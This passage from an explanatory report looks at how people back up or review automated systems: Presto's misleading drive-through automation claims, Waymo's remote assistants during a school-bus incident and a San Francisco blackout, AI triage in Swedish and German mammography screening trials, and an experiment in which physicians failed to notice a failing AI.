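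Jev's confidence is much less reliable on some tasks. When it rated the empathy in peer-support conversations, one of Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks, it gave 78% of the cases a confidence of at least 0.9 and got 62% of them wrong. Its confidence was useful on most of the other tasks, so a team that had tested it only on those would have had no warning. The researchers recommend checking confidence against a small set of human labels for each new task.

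The errors can also stay hidden indefinitely, because the team gets feedback only on the cases it hands over. If a few lucky results make a confidence level look reliable, the system stops handing over those cases and never finds out otherwise. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, address this with a method that assumes the worst about each confidence level until experts have reviewed enough cases. (It also counts the cost of a growing queue, which matters when many requests arrive at once.)

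A simpler solution is to send people a random sample of the letters the machine would otherwise sort on its own. By the rule of three, 3,000 letters without an error would show an error rate below 0.1%, and keying them at 5 cents each would cost only $150. But keyers who get 1% of addresses wrong would produce about 30 false alarms in that sample, so the team needs a more careful check. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems* calls establishing the true addresses "extremely expensive". Its plan was to collect a million handwritten images but establish the true addresses for only a smaller sample.

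### When the people are the product

Presto Automation sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system eliminated human order taking, and it reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found these claims misleading.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version built on Presto's own technology needed a person for every order. Software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered the order. A later version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders. The 95% figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order entered by a worker abroad could still count as automated.

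Some executives had objected internally. One wrote in January 2023 that Presto was telling investors about its accuracy without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and The D&O Diary notes that the company paid no civil penalty.

A system that sends most of its cases to people can still be worthwhile. In the mid-1990s USPS keyers also handled most of the addresses that reached the slower reader, and this still saved money. Keying cost about 3 cents and machine sorting half a cent, compared with 5.5 cents for sorting by hand, though these prices come from different years. Presto's service may have been good for restaurants too. Entrepreneur cites a study in which up to 14% of drive-through orders were wrong in 2023, so a remote worker who gets 95% right could be an improvement.

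The share of orders that people handle determines how labour costs grow with sales. Suppose a remote worker costs $6 an hour and spends a minute on each order, or 10 cents. If people handle 1% of orders, labour adds a tenth of a cent to the average order. If they handle 70%, it adds 7 cents, and a company that doubles its sales has to double its remote staff. An investor who believes the 95% figure would underestimate both the labour cost per order and the number of workers needed to grow.

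One way to tell whether human workers are a backstop or the product is to consider what the system could do without them. Presto's first version couldn't have taken a single order. USPS would still sort about 99% of its letters, but it still needs the backstop. In 2016, when the machines could read only 80% of packages, the manager of the Salt Lake City centre called it "a single point of failure" for the whole country.

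The trend also matters, because a company can reasonably start with people doing most of the work if their share then falls. USPS took eight years to cut the unread share from 65% to 10%. Presto moved faster, cutting people's share from 100% to 70% in nine months, but most restaurants using its own technology still had the old version in late 2023. Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares the following August. Its assets went to a venture capital group that December, according to Mira (2025), in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*, and the business continues as Presto Phoenix.

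Anyone buying or investing in such a system should ask what share of cases it handled without any human involvement, including by people employed at other companies, and how that share has changed from month to month.

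## Waymo's remote assistants: people on call for rare situations

When a Waymo car can't determine what to do, it can send a request to a remote assistant, a person in an office who looks at the car's camera views and answers a question or suggests a path. The car keeps control throughout. This is deferral, as at the post office, but a letter that a machine can't read can wait half an hour for a keyer, while the remote assistant has to answer within seconds because the car may be standing in the road.

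Other companies have similar arrangements. The truck company Aurora compares the remote assistant's job to that of a dispatcher who advises a human driver (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). If nobody answers, an Aurora truck should do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo explained its own system in a February 2026 letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating remote assistance. A request works like this:

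1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question. It may do this even when its software is confident enough to go ahead.
2. The question goes to a free assistant who has passed a test for that type of request. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty.
3. The assistant replies, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. The car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime, and in the "vast majority" of cases it resolves the question before the reply arrives.
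4. The car follows the advice or rejects it.

Assistants don't watch the cars between requests, and they can't steer them, except with a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo said it had used this tool only in training. Assistants also help after crashes. When a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and then directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

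About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Half of them work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. The extra fifth of a second per round trip would matter far more to someone steering a car than to someone who takes several seconds to answer a question.

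These figures also put a limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants were never idle, they would average less than two minutes per ride. That is too little time to drive the cars, but enough to answer several short questions per ride.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

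Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The NTSB's preliminary report uses video to describe what happened next. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus, and the Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. Then a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed, and there was no crash.

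The car stopped, then moved after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, so the software fault behind Waymo's December recall can't be the whole explanation. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the evidence, since the NTSB hasn't determined a probable cause. Its preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant said no. The assistant may have looked when the flashing lights appeared dark on video, or may have been misled by the four drivers who had just passed the bus as if it weren't loading, but both explanations are guesses. Waymo and the school district have since run tests with buses to study their lights and stop arms.

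The design of the question made the error more dangerous. The car was already waiting safely, and one person's wrong "no" was enough to send it past children. A wrong "yes" would only have kept it waiting a little longer.

This problem remains even when assistants are reliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car's software estimates a 95% chance that a bus is loading, and that assistants answer correctly 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 such buses, 950 are loading, and assistants wrongly say "no" for about 9.5 of them. The other 50 aren't loading, and assistants correctly say "no" for 49.5. So 9.5 of the 59 "no" answers, or about one in six, are wrong, and a car that always acted on a "no" would drive past a loading bus in those cases.

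The car should therefore combine the answer with its own evidence. It could also send the question to a second assistant whenever the first says "no". If the two make mistakes independently, the chance that the bus is loading after two "no" answers falls to about one in 500. Only 59 of the 1,000 cases would need a second opinion, so this would add little work. A second opinion would help less if the same unclear video misled both assistants.

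Waymo's cars are supposed to reject bad advice, and they do reject some. In one of the company's examples, an assistant suggests a path, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to cross that path. The car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect. But it requests help with a bus's signals because its software is uncertain about them, so if it relies on the assistant's answer, it has much less to check that answer against.

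The NTSB is still investigating. It has added another school-bus incident, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026, and the board's recommendations won't be binding.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

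This worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when confirmation requests rose far above the usual number. Assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections for a response. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

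The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that entered the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals.

The remaining stops caused serious trouble. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One of those fires had caused the power cut.

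The city also struggled to reach Waymo to get the cars moved. The Voice of San Francisco reports from a city hearing in March that emergency staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests for remote assistance, which had left cars in the road, had also delayed answers on the hotline.

### What the queue does

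An invented example shows how this can happen. Seventy assistants who take 30 seconds per answer can handle 140 requests a minute. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving through a blackout, and each meets a dark signal every three minutes and asks for confirmation half the time. They send 167 requests a minute, so the queue grows by 27 requests a minute.

It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. Each car drives for an average of six minutes between requests. If assistants answer 140 a minute, that keeps 140 × 6 = 840 cars moving, and the other 160 are standing still at any moment. The same calculation gives much worse results when fewer answers are available:

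| Blackout requests answered per minute | Cars standing still | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 140 (all 70 assistants) | 160 | 1.1 minutes |
| 100 (20 assistants are busy with other cities) | 400 | 4 minutes |
| 70 (each answer takes a minute) | 580 | 8.3 minutes |

Halving the number of answers makes the average wait about seven times longer. Real delays can be worse because waiting cars block one another, and answering the second car in a line doesn't help while the first is still waiting. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some cars may have to move before others can, and suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause spiralling delays.

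On an ordinary day, cars send largely unrelated requests, such as one about a double-parked van and another about a closed lane. If requests average 100 a minute and arrive independently, the number will be between 80 and 120 in about 95% of minutes, so a team that can handle 140 would usually have spare capacity. But a power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same question at once, and the size of that surge can't be predicted from the average.

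Waymo staffs its centres using forecasts of trips and miles by city and time of day. It also says that better software keeps reducing requests per mile, and that it will adjust staffing accordingly. This makes sense for ordinary days, but it can leave the fleet less prepared for an emergency as the software improves, unless the cars also send far fewer requests during emergencies. If the software improves enough for 35 assistants to cover normal demand, they can answer only 70 requests a minute in the next blackout, and 580 of the 1,000 cars in the example stand still.

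### Letting the cars ask less

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests for confirmation. It now marks areas with a power cut so that cars there can cross dark signals with fewer requests. It also set up an alert for sudden increases in these requests. In the example, if cars requested confirmation at one dark signal in ten instead of one in two, they would send 33 requests a minute, and the queue would disappear.

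This is probably the right fix. By Chow's rule, a car should need a stronger reason to ask for help when asking does more harm, and in a blackout each request also makes other cars wait.

Waymo hasn't disclosed how many of the 7,000 crossings an assistant confirmed or how often the assistant disagreed with the car, so it's unclear how many mistakes the confirmations prevented. Waymo loses little by asking fewer questions if assistants almost always agreed, but doing so could lead to more crashes if they sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of another.

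Koopman told Fortune that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Waymo said it had wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that the power company had been too optimistic about how soon it could restore electricity. Still, Waymo had known about dark traffic signals for five hours before the surge, which was enough time to prepare.

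The software was still partly at fault, because it left cars waiting in traffic. Waymo claims Level 4 automation, which means the car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. Smith says a car that stops in an active lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably hasn't reached that level.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman think companies should need further permits as their fleets grow, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, which could also cut the connection to the assistants and make extra staff useless.

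Reserve staff would still be useful in smaller emergencies, and a company can also limit demand for their help. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will add staff or take robotaxis out of service if necessary. Removing cars as the queue for help grows makes it much less likely that hundreds will be stranded, provided the company acts before the streets are jammed.

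### What the companies won't disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles get remote help and how often that help changes what the vehicle does. None would say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published in March 2026. All seven said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office doubts this because of the incident in Austin.

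Waymo called the figures trade secrets. It also argued that the number of requests doesn't measure how well its cars drive, since a car may send a request when it could proceed without help, and usually resolves the situation itself. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that companies measure these figures differently and that comparisons could be misleading.

These objections to publishing a raw count of requests are fair, but they are much weaker against Markey's other question, which was how often a person's input changes the vehicle's plan. A company could publish that rate for each type of request, along with how often the person was wrong. Both numbers would have helped in judging Waymo's confirmations at dark traffic signals.

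Markey's office also criticises Waymo for using assistants abroad, who need a local driving licence but not an American one. This is somewhat concerning because traffic rules differ, although Waymo trains these assistants on US road rules and has its US staff handle emergencies. But the person who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan. According to the report, average one-way delays range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the industry, and nobody has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Delays of that size made no practical difference in the San Francisco blackout, when cars waited for minutes.

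In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistants aren't inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. He has announced a bill that would set standards for their location, qualifications and connection delays, and require companies to report on their use. In *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, argues that openness would help the companies too, because people trust a technology more when they understand its limits.

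### New rules in California

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's order, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. Remote assistants need a valid driving licence, but the state dropped a plan to require a special permit for them, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Only people who drive vehicles remotely need the permit.

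The 30-second rule addresses the 53 minutes on hold, but it doesn't require a company to answer its own cars that quickly. A company could meet the rule by moving staff from answering cars to answering the hotline.

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can now limit a company's fleet size, hours or roads instead of suspending its whole permit. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred driverless Waymos from freeways after several drove into an active construction closure and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Nusca reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its cities, though it still provides more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

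Companies must also report immobilisations, including how long each lasted, whether the vehicle blocked emergency crews and whether several of the company's vehicles got stuck at once. That last item could reveal failures with a shared cause. But an immobilisation counts only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it away, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). More than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the power cut ended with the car driving on by itself, so Waymo would have had to report at most about 60 of them. A car that blocked an intersection for ten minutes while waiting for an assistant and then drove on by itself wouldn't be reported.

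## Breast cancer screening: using AI to decide which scans get two readers

Waymo's remote assistants see only the situations that a car sends them, but radiologists in breast cancer screening look at every scan. The standard in European programmes is for two radiologists to read each one. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested whether an AI system could pick out the few scans that need a second reader.

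Cancers are so rare in screening that the plain error rate is useless. In the trial's comparison group, where two radiologists read each scan without AI, 355 of 52,872 women had a cancer that screening found or that appeared later as a missed case. A reader who called every scan normal would have been right 99.3% of the time. The radiologists were right only 98.4% of the time, because they also called back 765 women who turned out not to have cancer. Screening programmes therefore use other measures:

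- Recall means calling a woman back for more tests after a suspicious scan. Most recalled women don't have cancer.
- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose cancer the screening finds.
- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly clears.
- An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening failed to find it. Some were visible on the scan and some grew afterwards.

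A reader who called every scan normal would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. Two Swedish radiologists working without AI had a specificity of 98.5% and a sensitivity of 73.8%, so they missed about a quarter of the cancers. The German programme also finds only about 70% of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

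The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. After each woman was scanned, software randomly assigned her images to standard double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

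The AI system, Transpara, gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. It is calibrated to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but only 7.2% of scans in the trial got a 10.

| AI score | Radiologists | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Riskiest 1% | Two | The same, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm |

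The radiologists saw the overall score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after examining the scan themselves. Each mark had its own score from 1 to 98. The radiologists could also refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

Showing the score early was deliberate, because a radiologist who sees a low score should raise fewer false alarms, and one who sees a high score should look harder. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". But the same bias could make a radiologist skim a low-scored scan that contains a cancer, and no second radiologist would look at it. The experiments in the next section show that wrong AI suggestions do mislead doctors.

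In MASAI, a person read every scan and the AI decided which ones got a second reader, unlike deferral at the post office, where the machine handles the easy letters alone. If the AI gave a scan with cancer a low score, one person still read it. The triage also needed the AI only to rank scans well, so its scores didn't have to be calibrated.

The AI's ranking seems good enough to decide which scans get two readers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian study of past scans, found that 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening had a score of 10 from version 1.7 of the software, the version MASAI used. If that share also holds in Sweden and there are six detectable cancers per 1,000 women, the 72 scans with a score of 10 contain about five of them, or one in every 14 scans. The other 928 scans contain fewer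 than one on average, or about one in every 1,200. A second reader is therefore far more likely to find a cancer in a scan from the first group.

### More cancers found with 44% fewer readings

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the counts in the 2025 paper. The numbers of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

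| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women in the AI group, and only seven of those extra recalls were false alarms. The saving in readings was already 44% in the first interim analysis, which covered 80,033 women. (It is a saving in readings, not in hours, and a high-risk scan probably takes longer than an average one.)

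The gain in detection was smaller at that stage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim rates as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The final gain was 29%, so the gain among the remaining 26,000 women must have been more than 50%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew because the radiologists were learning to work with the AI and coming to trust it. That's plausible, but the difference between the early and late results is small enough that it could be due to chance.

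Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because they show what screening missed. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20%, and it narrowly did. It would have needed about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), which is encouraging, although the numbers are small.

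The sensitivity result is statistically significant but hard to interpret. The share of cancers missed fell by a quarter, from 26% to 20%, while interval cancers fell by only an eighth. The two figures differ because sensitivity is calculated only from diagnosed cancers, and the AI group had more of them. It had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, for a total of 420 compared with 355 in the other group.

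Women were randomly assigned to the two groups, so the comparison group probably had a similar number of cancers, with about 65 still undiagnosed, though chance could explain part of the gap in diagnoses. If those 65 would have become dangerous, standard reading missed them, and its true sensitivity was about 62%. If they would never have caused harm, finding such cancers with AI did not benefit patients, and leaving them out puts sensitivity with AI at about 77%. The improvement that matters to patients could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 18 percentage points.

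### Marks or second readings?

The second readings can't explain why the AI group did better, because it had far fewer of them. Scans with a score of 10 got two readers in both groups, but nearly all the others got only one in the AI group. The information the AI gave radiologists probably more than made up for the missing second readings. Radiologists also knew which group each scan belonged to, so they may have read more carefully when they knew nobody would check them.

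Using one reader for low-scoring scans probably missed few additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports on 949 cancers that screening had found with two readers. Only 69 had an AI score below 10, and in 21 of those, just one of the two radiologists had thought the scan suspicious. If a single radiologist had read the scans scoring below 10, about half of those 21 cancers, or 1% of the 949, would have been missed. Dropping the second reader for every scan would presumably miss many more cancers. In a Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader alone had a sensitivity of 63.7%.

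MASAI can't show how much of the gain came from the marks, because radiologists in the AI group also got the scores and the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. Separating these effects would take a trial with more groups, for example one where radiologists see the marks but every scan gets two readers, and another where the scores determine which scans get two readers but the marks are hidden.

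*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each scan. With AI support, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.01, a gain of 14%, and recalls did not change significantly. AI support can therefore help a radiologist working alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's results, and replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI raised detection by only 4%. Hernström and colleagues think detection may have risen more in MASAI because its radiologists could see the AI's information as they read. Different software could also explain the difference.

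The radiologists' judgment mattered too. The AI put 655 scans in the riskiest group, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%. Recalling everyone in the group would have added about 400 recalls, and if few of those women had cancer, false alarms would have risen by about half.

### PRAIM: a warning after the radiologist says "normal"

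The German PRAIM study used AI differently, with two radiologists still reading every scan. Its report, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covers 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

Vara's software labelled about 57% of the scans "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had what the company calls a safety net. The radiologist first read the scan without help. If they judged it unsuspicious, the software showed a warning and outlined the suspicious area, and they could change their judgment or dismiss the warning.

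In the AI group of 260,739 women, the warnings led to cancer diagnoses as follows:

| Safety net | Scans |
|---|---|
| AI finds the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist calls it unsuspicious and gets a warning | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepts the warning | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Those 204 were 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed them. The radiologists also rejected 1,156 warnings, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

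Overall, the study estimates that AI support raised detection by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 6% to 31%), from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls fell slightly, from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The safety net's 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the warnings could account for most of the gain. MASAI provides less evidence about which part of the AI's help mattered.

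PRAIM's weakness is that radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan. Some used it for the scans the AI had labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. The AI group therefore got more of the easy scans, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis. They gave more weight to scans that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it, based on who read them and whether the AI had labelled them normal.

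This correction made a big difference. Before it, the detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a gain of only 8%. Recalls were also higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4. The researchers chose the method after testing several on simulated data, and checked it with a fake intervention, which correctly showed almost no effect. It makes sense that the correction raised the detection gain, because the AI group had fewer cancers to find. But a result that depends so heavily on a correction is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Some of the comparison readings also weren't entirely free of AI, because a radiologist who switched software had already seen that a scan lacked the "normal" label.

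### Letting the AI clear scans alone

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans labelled normal. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 of these scans, or about one in 7,700. Without those 20, the gain in detection would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%. Reading work would have fallen by 57%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI.

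Reading a scan labelled normal took 39 seconds on average, so reading each one twice would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer found. The other scans took 67 seconds each, or 2.4 hours per cancer. These figures are rough because the study timed only readings in the AI viewer. A health service short of radiologists could probably find more cancers by using those 170 hours for something else. Still, without those readings, 20 women would have had their cancers found later, and many people would find it harder to accept a miss when no doctor had looked at the scan.

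The calculation also leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. In the Norwegian data, 109 of the 305 interval cancers had AI scores from 1 to 7, including 23 with the lowest score. Radiologists had read all of those scans, and either they missed the cancers or there was nothing to see yet. Clearing such scans automatically wouldn't have made those results worse, but it would remove any chance that a more attentive reader might catch some of the cancers.

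ScreenTrustCAD found that using the AI alone for the first reading detected 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists did, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. Radiologists would still have decided by consensus whom to recall among the patients whose scans the AI flagged, but nobody would have looked at the other scans.

A much larger trial of replacing one reader is now under way in the UK. The National Health Service has begun recruiting for EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), sets out three groups:

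- Two people read each scan, as now.
- One person reads each scan, and the AI replaces the second reader.
- The AI scores each scan first. One person reads the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, much as in MASAI. Scans with a very high score always go to arbitration, where a third expert or a panel decides.

None of the groups lets the AI clear a scan alone. The investigators want to detect at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, with no more than two extra recalls. The EDITH trial is due to run until July 2029. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

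### Harmless cancers, other clinics and new software

The most serious objection to these results is overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm, so the woman is treated unnecessarily. The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. In PRAIM, the most common kind of in situ cancer made up about 60% of the extra cancers found, which totaled one per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

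MASAI's results look better. Of its 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. The AI group also had ten more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, concludes that the extra cancers suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis".

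That conclusion seems a little early. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the slowest-growing kind, and interval cancers fell by only 11. Hernström and colleagues say that long-term follow-up is needed to confirm the benefit. Fewer advanced cancers in the next screening round would be good evidence for it. The total number of cancers in that round would be less informative, because it could include harmless ones that standard reading missed the first time.

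As Hernström and colleagues acknowledge, MASAI also used only one AI system and one make of scanner, in a region where radiologists recall few women. Its 16 radiologists were experienced, and 11 of them read more than 5,000 scans a year. Less experienced readers might have accepted more of the AI's false alarms or relied more on its low scores. PRAIM included 119 radiologists of varying experience and scanners from five manufacturers, but it too tested only one company's AI. EDITH will randomly assign one of several approved AI systems to each of about 30 centres and compare the systems on the same scans near the end of the trial.

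The software also changes. In the Norwegian comparison, version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. This update would send more cancers to a second reader, but another could send fewer, much as a new Waymo release made its cars worse around school buses. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, so the study's results are an average over several versions.

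A clinic would be slow to notice a harmful update from its own results. If it screens 50,000 women a year at MASAI's rates, it should expect about 80 interval cancers, which take up to two years to appear. Even a rise to 95 could be due to chance. Testing each new version on old scans with known outcomes, as the Norwegian researchers did, would catch changes in the scores before the version is used on patients, but not changes in how radiologists respond to them. EDITH's investigators plan to develop a method for monitoring AI after a national rollout and will record how readers behave with each AI system.

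## Doctors checking an AI that has started to fail

A clinic's own cancer figures may take two years to reveal a harmful software update. Until then, the clinic depends on its doctors to notice that the AI has got worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors can do this. The study gave 48 German-speaking physicians an AI that became less and less reliable, without warning them.

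Each physician classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with the AI's answer provided for each one. The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the recordings were normal, so at 50% the AI was no better than random guessing. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound came from a different recording, as an extra sign of a fault.

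The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

Half the physicians had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. The accuracy of these first judgments stayed steady throughout. But in the last block, the group's final accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Because the AI was always wrong by then, everyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. The reported spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27 points for the gap between the groups, so it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that judging first helped.

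The physicians seem to have doubted themselves more than the AI. Their confidence in their own first judgments fell, even though those judgments were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0, the neutral point on a five-point scale, while the AI was getting everything wrong. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy gave the AI too much authority.

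The study has limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. Participants couldn't examine patients or look at other test results. The AI went from good to useless within 40 recordings, always in the same order, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. The mismatched pictures could have caused some of the errors in the last block, though the AI's answers are the more likely cause because the physicians' first judgments didn't get worse with the same pictures.

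### When review adds errors

The physicians were also right less often than the AI in the first block, when it was working well (81% of the time, compared with 90%). A reviewer can correct the AI's mistakes, but can also replace its correct answers with wrong ones.

Let e be the AI's error rate. The catch rate, s, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The error rate after review is:

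e × (1 − s) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases with an error rate of 1%, and reviewers wrongly change 0.5% of its correct answers. If they catch 70% of the 100 errors, 30 remain and they add about 50 new ones, for a total of 80. If they catch only 40%, the total is 110, which is worse than no review. The same reviewers would have very different effects on a worse or a better AI:

| AI's error rate | Errors without review | After review, 70% caught | After review, 40% caught |
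|---|---|---|---|
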